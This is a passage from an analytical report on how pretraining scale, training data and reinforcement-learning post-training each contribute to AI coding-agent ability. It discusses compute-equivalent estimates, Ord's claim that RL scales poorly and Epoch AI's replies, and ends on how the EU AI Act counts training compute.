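Other comparisons in the table are harder to explain by size. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B are similar in size but a generation apart, and the newer one scores more than four times as high with SWE-agent. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 beats it on everything except web research. These results are evidence against scale as the main cause, but they don't support post-training as the main cause either, because none of the models had been post-trained.

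### Inside one pretraining run

The choice of training text may be part of the explanation. The success rate of Qin and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model rose from 10.15% to 27.30% during the stage that introduced agent transcripts and longer training texts. The logs of each attempt show which behaviours changed.

By the end of the previous stage, which included question-answering and instruction-following text, about 97% of the model's tool calls were valid. Yet only 36% of its attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and 10% solved the task. After the stage with transcripts, 64% of attempts produced a usable patch, and the model ran tests in 66% of attempts. It also got stuck in loops less often. Since the model could already format commands, the new training seems to have taught it to carry a task through.

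The model's other checkpoints give weak evidence that the transcripts mattered more than the longer texts. Extending the training texts from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added 2.7 points, and extending them to 256,000 added another 0.7. The score rose 4.4 points over the last third of the transcript stage, when neither the text length nor the type of data changed. But 32,000 tokens may be enough for most of these tasks, in which case the earlier extension to that length could have mattered a lot.

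The model's average score on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09 points over that last third. A regulator or rival who watched only those benchmarks would have missed the improvement in agentic ability.

### From base model to finished agent

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their developers' post-trained releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B went from 34.2% to 49.4%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.7% to 74.0%. The researchers warn that these gaps don't measure the effect of post-training, because the base models ran in ASAP with the help of borrowed steps, while the finished models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold and could use a chat format they had trained on.

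The post-trained models were mostly more persistent than their base models. After a failed test, Qwen's base model revised its code 32% of the time, and its post-trained version did so 64% of the time. MiMo's base model left the code unchanged in 35% of attempts, often because it never stopped exploring, while its post-trained version did so in under 2%. Qin and colleagues conclude that the base models already contain several parts of an agent's workflow and that the post-trained models carry them out more consistently. That would mean post-training mostly draws out existing ability.

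The results of repeated attempts fit this reading for Qwen but not for MiMo. Given eight attempts at each task, Qwen's base model solved 56.2% of them at least once, more than its finished version solved in a single attempt. MiMo's base model solved only 59.4% in eight attempts, while its finished version solved 74.0% in one. Each doubling of attempts also helped less than the last, adding 8.8 points, then 7.3, then 5.6. On that trend, MiMo's base model would need hundreds of attempts to catch up, if it ever did.

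GLM-4.5 is a more extreme case. Its base model scored 16.0% with ASAP, and Zhipu reports 64.2% for the finished model in a harness it chose. The weaker base became a much better agent than Qwen3.5-35B, which suggests that developers' post-training can matter more than how well the base model works as an agent. It could also mean that ASAP works poorly with GLM-4.5.

Qin and colleagues held post-training constant by giving four base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples, then ran each in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

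| Model | Base, with ASAP | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 24.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 37.5 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning didn't change the models' ranking, and Qwen3.5-35B still scored almost twice as high as the similarly sized Qwen3-30B, so this much fine-tuning couldn't erase the effect of pretraining. But the weaker models gained more, when they should have gained less if a better base multiplies the effect of post-training. The fine-tuning probably taught them basic habits that the Qwen3.5 models already had. It was also far lighter than a commercial recipe and included no RL, which may depend on the base differently.

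### Does a better base model make RL more productive?

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the only one of these RL experiments that used coding agents. Cursor gave versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model the same amount of RL, and those with a lower loss (a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text) on its private codebase earned higher rewards afterward. Because the amount of RL didn't vary, the test can't show whether the better versions gained more from it or only started ahead.

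Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages. They used chess because a computer can check every move and small models can learn to play:

1. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess.
2. They fine-tuned each model on chess puzzles, teaching it to write out several possible lines of play before choosing one.
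3. They ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, and fitted the results with one equation:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term is the score a model reaches when C equals C_ref, and g is the number of points it gains each time RL compute grows tenfold.

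If the effects of pretraining and RL simply added, g would be the same for every model. Shen and colleagues found that g rose with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and, less strongly, with model size. A tenfold increase in RL therefore helped a model more if it had trained on more games. This is the clearest evidence that the effects of the two stages multiply. The researchers measured g on puzzles of medium difficulty because the best models were already close to the maximum on easy ones.

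Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of models after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest. It predicted their scores before RL less well, so RL exposed differences between base models that their earlier scores had partly hidden. Cursor similarly chose Kimi K2.5 for its coding knowledge over GLM-5, although GLM-5 was the better agent at the time.

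A developer dividing compute between pretraining and RL should also give RL a larger share as the total budget grows. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, nearly all of the compute should go into pretraining, because RL achieves little when it starts from a poorly pretrained model.

Chess is a narrow test, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens and a single right answer at each move. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text, testing 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. All the checkpoints were the same size, so these results don't show the effect of model size.

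In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) directly compared increasing model size with adding pretraining data. Their baseline model had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of which were mathematics. One variant had 4 billion parameters and was pretrained on the same text. The other kept 1 billion parameters but was pretrained on 10 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning. They then trained all three models with RL on mathematics problems.

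On a benchmark of competition problems, the larger model scored higher than the original both before and after RL, but RL raised its score by no more than it raised the original's. The small model with extra mathematics in its pretraining data gained much more from RL. Its pretraining took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10^21 for the larger model. Making more attempts per problem during RL did not improve the final result, so using more RL compute this way couldn't replace the missing data.

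In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, and their results allow the same comparison. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems for models that had the same 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, mostly mathematics, followed by the same fine-tuning and RL.

| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After RL | Gain from RL |
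|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 | 6.0 |

RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 points in every case, with no clear relation to model size or the amount of general pretraining. The 4-billion-parameter model was no better than the small one after 80 billion tokens but far better after 160 billion, both before and after RL. Its higher final score therefore came from a higher score before RL.

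Qi and colleagues varied the amount of mathematical text in continued pretraining from 2 billion to 42 billion tokens, and the gain from RL tended to grow with it. With no continued pretraining, models sometimes performed worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone.

These results suggest that pretraining increases the gains from RL only when the pretraining text is relevant to the task. That would explain why Shen and colleagues found such a strong effect of pretraining tokens, since their corpus was entirely chess. It also fits Arctic-SWE, the coding-agent project by Liu and colleagues, in which a 9-billion-parameter model gained no more from RL than a 4-billion-parameter one. The models in all these comparisons are much smaller than Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and size might increase the gains from RL at that scale.

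### Does RL only sharpen what the base model can do?

If a base model can already solve a problem occasionally and RL only makes it succeed more often, then pretraining sets the limit on what the finished model can do. Researchers call this sharpening. They test for it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n attempts at a problem and c of them succeeded, the estimate is:

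pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 46% and pass@4 is 79%. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model succeeds, and pass@k for a large k shows how much it can solve at all. Sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lowers it.

The dispute grew out of a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, who argued that RL mainly strengthens reasoning that the base model already favours. According to Shen and colleagues, the study found that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem. Most of the evidence since then has come from mathematics and coding problems, where a model can sometimes reach the right answer by luck.

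Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, looked for the same effect in agents. They compared 14 base models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families with their released, post-trained versions on three benchmarks of tool use, including WebShop, in which an agent shops on a simulated website. Each model made up to 128 attempts at every task. The base models ran in a simple harness with forgiving rules for tool calls.

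The post-trained models usually did better on a single attempt (pass@1), but the base models often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On WebShop, the largest Gemma base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. Post-training raised both the share of tasks that the model solved every time, from 0% to 26%, and the share that it never solved, from 12% to 44%. Larger base models needed fewer attempts to catch up. Within the Gemma family, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its post-trained version after about 3 attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter one still hadn't after 128.

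This is the strongest evidence here that pretraining scale sets an agent's limit, but it has weaknesses. The developers don't disclose their training data or recipes, so the study is limited to observing finished models. The post-trained models also ran in each benchmark's default scaffold, with thinking mode switched off. Switching off thinking removes part of what post-training taught models that learned during RL to reason before acting.

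The headline measure, the "sharpening tax", is also easy to misread. It is how much more the base model benefits from retries than the post-trained model does, and it was positive in 36 of 42 cases at 128 attempts. The tax can be positive even when a model loses nothing. If post-training raised the chance of success on every task from 10% to 50%, both versions would solve practically everything in 128 attempts, but the post-trained model would need fewer retries, so the tax would be about 0.06. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that faster success and lost coverage both raise the tax, and they report the two effects separately. The pass@k curves are easier to interpret.

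Oh and colleagues also ran RL themselves, which removes the doubt about undisclosed recipes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made the model's sampling during training more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered, pass@1 reached 61.1% and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%. Much of the drop in pass@128 therefore came from the training method, and a developer could avoid it.

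Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* plots the model's average score and its best score from several attempts over the course of RL, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. Both rise steadily, and Cursor concludes that RL widened the set of problems its model could solve. This supports the view that post-training adds ability, and it comes from a large RL run on realistic coding work. But the report is a company's account of its own model, which outsiders can't check, and the comparison begins after continued pretraining and fine-tuning, not with the original base model.

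Some of the disagreement comes from which model RL starts with. Bansal and colleagues applied RL to a base model with no fine-tuning first, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned the model first, fine-tuning raised pass@32 sharply and RL then lowered it slightly. Models with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining ended with about the same pass@32 either way, but someone who compared them only before and after RL would see new ability in the first case and sharpening in the second.

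Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left RL little to discover. Repetition may matter too. Qi and colleagues found that pass@16 dropped when RL trained on the same 100,000 examples more than about four times, even as the proportion of correct answers kept rising. Cursor never trains on the same task twice, which might be why Composer 2 didn't lose coverage, but nobody has tested this.

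Shen and colleagues found in a study of individual chess moves that RL can sharpen existing preferences and discover new moves at the same time. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose. A flat pass@k curve therefore doesn't prove that RL taught the model nothing new.

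Even pure sharpening could turn a poor agent into a useful one. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but reliability still matters more as tasks get longer. Someone who runs a base model 128 times needs a way to recognise the successful attempt and a setting where the failures do no damage. Oh and colleagues suggest scientific discovery as a good use for base models, since one success can be worth many failures. Pass@1 is the better measure for an agent that edits a company's live database, because a failed attempt can do damage.

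### Pretraining data as a third variable

In most of these experiments, the text a model trained on made a large difference that you couldn't see from its size or compute. The usual formula for compute multiplies active parameters by tokens, so a token of agent transcript counts the same as a token from a recipe website.

Qi and colleagues trained one pretrained model on 50 billion more tokens, using four different mixtures of mathematics and general web text, and then fine-tuned each version the same way. The four versions had the same size and compute. Their accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems ranged from 15.2% to 21.0%, while a version without the extra tokens got 6.0%. The scores don't rise or fall smoothly with the share of mathematics, so some of the spread between the mixtures is probably chance. The much larger gap between 6.0% and any of the mixtures is harder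 to attribute to chance, though those models also had more compute.

A model can also score worse than another with equal pretraining compute because its size is a poor choice for that compute. In the *EvoLM* table, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion each took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP of general pretraining. After RL, the smaller model scored 20.1% and the larger one 15.7%.

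For agents, the relevant data seems to be code and records of agents at work, and developers have begun to use a lot of it. Zhipu's mid-training stage for GLM-4.5 was partly for "agentic" capacity, and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5, jointly with Cursor, on trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents use Cursor's coding tool. This makes it harder to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The best agents to record are usually already post-trained, so a base model that learns from their transcripts gets some of the benefit of another model's RL through ordinary next-token prediction, even if no compute has been spent on RL for the base model itself.

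This complicates all three hypotheses, because each attributes agentic ability to the amount of pretraining or post-training. The Qwen3.5 models might be better agents than GLM-4.5 before post-training because their developers used more transcripts, better code or a better architecture. Qin and colleagues can measure the difference between these base models but can't explain it, because no developer in their comparison has published enough about its pretraining text.

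## How much pretraining compute is a post-training upgrade worth?

In the small-model experiments, the benefit of RL varied with the base model, the training text and the task. Forecasters still often use a single number, the compute-equivalent gain, to express a post-training improvement in terms of pretraining compute. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. A technique with a gain of 5 on a benchmark raises the score as much as five times the training compute would.

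### From a benchmark score to a multiple of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on unrelated benchmarks. They converted each improvement into training compute in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
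2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the technique would need to score *p\**.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

Each model should have the best balance of parameters and training tokens for its compute. If the larger model in step 3 is badly balanced, it scores lower than it should, which makes the technique look more valuable than it is.

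One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a language model with about 6 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Its pretraining took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 6 billion × 262 million, or about 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the pretraining. GPT-3, which had no tools, took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, about 21 times as much as Toolformer, but scored lower on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in pretraining compute. This is a minimum, because Toolformer beat GPT-3 instead of matching it. In translation, Toolformer did no better than before, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain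 there is 1, equivalent to no extra pretraining compute.

Other cases need an assumption about how scores grow with compute. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate answers so that a system can submit the highest-rated one. Having people mark every step of the training solutions, instead of having a program check only the final answers, raised accuracy in mathematics by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better marking is equivalent to about 8 times the pretraining compute (200^(8/20)).

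The table gives some of the survey's other estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80× |
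| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training on human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single estimate.

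Some estimates are too high to believe. A curve fitted to results for Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, implied that the fine-tuning was worth 1,700 times as much pretraining compute on a hard mathematics benchmark. Adding a vote among many answers raised the estimate to 1.2 million times. On easier school mathematics problems, the fine-tuning alone was worth only about 5 times as much compute. The high estimates may arise only because extra pretraining barely helps on the hard benchmark, so any technique that does help seems equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Estimates may also be inflated because researchers have more reason to publish a comparison with a larger model when their own technique wins.

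The gain can also change with model size. For example, step-by-step prompting helps large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where a new method using compute C/f(C) matches an old one using C. A figure such as "20 times" is f(C) at one level of compute, and it could be quite different for a model trained with a thousand times more compute.

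### What reasoning models changed

The 2023 survey's figures for how much compute post-training takes are its most outdated. DeepSeek's post-training compute for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pretraining compute, and Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than it took to pretrain the base model. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 saves a lot of compute if it uses 1% as much as pretraining, but may save little or none if it uses several times as much.

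Davidson and colleagues also worried that many people outside the largest companies could upgrade frontier models, because the techniques were so cheap. Small teams can still improve open models a lot, as Together AI did with DeepSWE. But copying a frontier developer's current RL training takes a budget comparable to that of a pretraining run.

Several of the 2023 techniques did not change inference compute, whereas RL-trained reasoning models get much of their advantage from generating far more tokens.

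Davidson and colleagues' survey gave no estimate for most agent scaffolds, because a bare language model couldn't do the tasks at all, which left no baseline score to compare against. With Qin and colleagues' log format, the best base models now solve almost 40% of SWE-bench Verified. In principle, researchers could use a series of base models of increasing size to estimate how much more pretraining would match a finished agent's score, but nobody has trained such a series and published the result.

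### Epoch AI's tenfold estimate

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, a reasoning model, on three question-answering benchmarks: GPQA (difficult science questions) and two sets of mathematics problems.

When it explained why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI turned the estimate around: with reasoning techniques, a developer can cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. It illustrated this with round numbers:

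- Old method: $200 million of pretraining + $2 million of post-training = $202 million
- Reasoning techniques: $20 million of pretraining + $2 million of post-training = $22 million

The final run costs about one-ninth as much. Post-training costs the same in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from a better method. The illustration doesn't include the cost of the experiments that led to that method.

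Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it depends on the benchmark. It may not carry over to agents, because none of the three benchmarks tests tool use, and RL on reasoning problems did little to improve R1-0528 as a coding agent. The estimate also includes what o1 gained over GPT-4o by thinking for longer, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

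Post-training techniques also keep improving, so the discount might grow each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements make models three times more efficient each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, concludes that algorithmic progress of all kinds, including post-training, cut the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability 16- to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier research on pretraining up to 2023 had found a threefold cut per year. The 16- to 60-fold figure is based on the models that reached each level with the least training compute, and they may have needed less partly because they learned from the outputs of larger models.

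### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reached a much less favourable exchange rate for RL. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), asked what happens when a developer keeps the method and increases the amount of RL. His calculation runs as follows:

1. When OpenAI launched o1, it published a chart with two panels. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Each covers about a 100-fold increase.
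2. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rises only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times the compute.
3. A chart from the o3 launch agrees. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.
4. A tenfold increase in RL is therefore worth about a threefold increase in inference. OpenAI's comparisons fit this, since o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and could match it with about a third of the tokens.
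5. Two earlier studies estimated that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute.
6. By the rule in step 4, 1,000 times the inference is worth 1,000,000 times the RL. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, so matching one generation through RL alone would take a millionfold increase.

Multiplying RL compute by R has a compute-equivalent gain (Davidson and colleagues' term) of about R^(1/3), so ten times the RL compute is worth about 2.2 times the pretraining compute. One reason may be that RL learns from very little information. In his November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

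The result is sensitive to how one reads the charts. If 100 times the RL compute adds exactly 33 points and the line is straight, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute, and matching a GPT generation takes about 280,000 times. Ord's conclusion would still hold with these figures.

He also argues that RL mostly helps by teaching models to use longer reasoning. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, which has no reasoning mode, with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. At the same answer length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as many tokens. This kind of RL raised training costs by perhaps 1%, but a customer who wants the full improvement pays for 30 times as much inference on every use.

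### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that if a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference is often more efficient than extra RL. It disputes Ord's slope for RL, which he took from a few points on charts that OpenAI first published without numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If the slope for RL were twice what Ord estimated, matching a GPT generation would take 1,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000.

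Epoch AI also thinks the extra cost of inference is temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. It cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly for real work.

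Inference output can also become training data. A developer can run a strong model at length on hard problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and fine-tune a smaller model on them. The long reasoning happens once, and the smaller model can then solve similar problems with less compute. DeepSeek did something similar when it used six specialist models to generate training data for V3.2. This weakens Ord's distinction between a one-off training cost and a permanent inference cost, though the smaller model still has to be good enough to learn from the examples.

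Another objection is that the public comparisons change several things at once. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that Sonnet 3.7 shares a base with 3.6, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably started from different weights. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which is what he would expect if GPT-5 had ten times the RL. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 had, so the comparison is consistent with his rule but can't confirm it.

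For agents, the weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that inference can replace RL. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not have done before with any amount of extra inference. It adds that RL does this largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so Ord is still right that users pay more per task. In one small example, MiMo-V2.5's base model solved fewer coding tasks in eight attempts than the finished model solved in one.

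Cursor's figures allow a rough check of Ord's rate for coding agents. Cursor's own compute grew 1.9-fold between Composer 2 and 2.5, which at Ord's rate is worth about a 1.2-fold increase in pretraining compute (1.9^(1/3)). GPT-4.5 gained about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified per doubling of pretraining compute, so a 1.2-fold increase should add less than 1 point. Composer 2.5 gained 6 to 11 points, though the benchmarks differ and Cursor also changed its training methods. Either Ord's rate underestimates the value of RL compute for agentic coding, or the changes in method mattered more than the added compute. If the methods mattered more, RL could keep improving agents for some time after developers can no longer afford to scale it.

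### Why the discount shrinks

Ord also notes, as Epoch AI does, that scaling RL adds little to total compute only while RL is a small part of the budget. This point does not depend on an exchange rate. If RL uses a fraction r of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). The table counts pretraining as 1 unit.

| RL before the increase | Total before | Total after 10 times the RL | Growth in total |
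|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2× |

The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3, in which OpenAI increased RL tenfold with 9% more compute. The third row shows where he thought xAI already was. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 seems to show as much compute for RL as for pretraining, though xAI gave no absolute figures.

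At Ord's rate, ten times the RL gives the same improvement in every row, equal to that from 2.2 times the pretraining. The extra pretraining takes 1.2 more units of compute, while the extra RL takes 9r more. RL therefore takes less compute only while r is below about 0.13, or about 0.4 if the slope for RL is twice as steep. Developers who have reached parity (r = 1) are past both thresholds.

Ord estimated that developers had scaled RL up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean building a million data centres of the same size. In his October post, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase, and in the November preprint he allowed for a tenfold or 100-fold increase.

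By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI's discount shrinks as post-training takes a larger share of spending. In its illustration, post-training costs a tenth as much as the smaller model's pretraining, and the final run is about 9 times cheaper than under the old method. If the developer spent $20 million on each stage, the run would be only 5 times cheaper. With Composer 2.5's split of 85 to 15, it would be 1.5 times cheaper. These figures understate what the developer gets for the money, because the additional RL would presumably also produce a better model. Still, a tenfold cut in pretraining compute can be a much smaller cut in all-in training compute, which includes pretraining, continued pretraining and post-training.

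Once RL takes up much of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget, which Epoch AI estimates is growing about 4-fold per year. At Ord's rate, quadrupling RL compute is worth about as much as increasing pretraining compute 1.6-fold.

### How to divide a fixed budget

If Ord's rate held at every scale, a developer with a fixed compute budget would want to maximise P × R^(1/3), where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. The maximum comes when P is three times R, so RL would take a quarter of the budget, whatever its size. Cursor put far more than a quarter into its own training because it started from Kimi K2.5, which was already pretrained. A company that starts from another developer's open model has good reason to spend most of its compute on post-training.

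In the chess experiments, the best share for RL rose with the budget, which doesn't support a constant share. Shen and colleagues also used their equation to predict the best number of pretraining tokens for budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. The predicted number stayed close to what the standard rule for pretraining alone recommends, so planning to do RL later gave little reason to use pretraining compute differently.

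*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. In its model, pretraining always gets the largest share of compute, and the best share for RL rises at first and then falls as the budget grows. One difference is that the model also divides compute between RL and supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning takes a growing share of the post-training budget as that budget increases. When the worked examples contain errors, fine-tuning is worth less and the best share for RL goes up. Applying either study to frontier models means extrapolating far beyond its evidence, because frontier budgets are at least a thousand times larger than the largest that Shen and colleagues considered.

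A fixed amount of RL compute can also produce different results depending on how the developer uses it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that returns to RL depend on total compute and on the match between the base model and the training problems. It recommends using a small budget to try more problems with few attempts at each, and a larger one to make more attempts per problem, up to a limit.

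Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held RL compute roughly constant and varied what it paid for. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and split the compute three ways:

total = search + learning + reward

Search is the compute for generating rollouts, learning is the compute for updating the weights, and reward is the compute for scoring. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it gets less training for the same money. In one configuration, the same budget covered 65 update steps for the smallest model and only about 14 for the largest.

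When a simple rule scored the answers, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to learning. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each reasoning step, the best share was about 44%, because the scoring model used part of the budget. The best split also depended on the test. Accuracy on new problems was usually highest with the most updates, while scores from a model that judged the quality of the reasoning were highest at a middle setting.

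The best run under each scoring method got between 69.8% and 71.4% of 500 problems right, a spread that chance could easily produce. On held-out data, always predicting the average reward, whatever the split, was more accurate than any of the curves that Wilhelm and Kao fitted. They also used tiny compute budgets, on the order of 10^16 FLOP, and trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The study supports the claim that RL compute can go to quite different uses better than it supports any particular split. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report the compute for rollouts, updates and scoring separately, which no frontier developer discussed here does.

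## Which kinds of compute do laws and proposed caps count?

A law that relies on training compute has to specify which compute counts and who is responsible for the total when one company pretrains a model and another post-trains it, as when Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5.

Every law discussed here sets a compute threshold above which developers may still train but have extra duties. Compute caps exist only as proposals. None of these laws or caps counts pretraining compute alone, and the only proposal here to do so is in a 2024 paper on how to set thresholds.

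### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider, usually the company that puts it on the EU market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

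The Act's preamble includes compute from pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but doesn't mention RL. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The total includes:

- any compute that directly contributes to updating the weights
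- generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away (if it keeps 10 samples out of 100, it counts all 100)
- the earlier training of any weights that the developer reuses

It leaves out:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model
- experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something
- training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one
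- training separate models that score answers during RL

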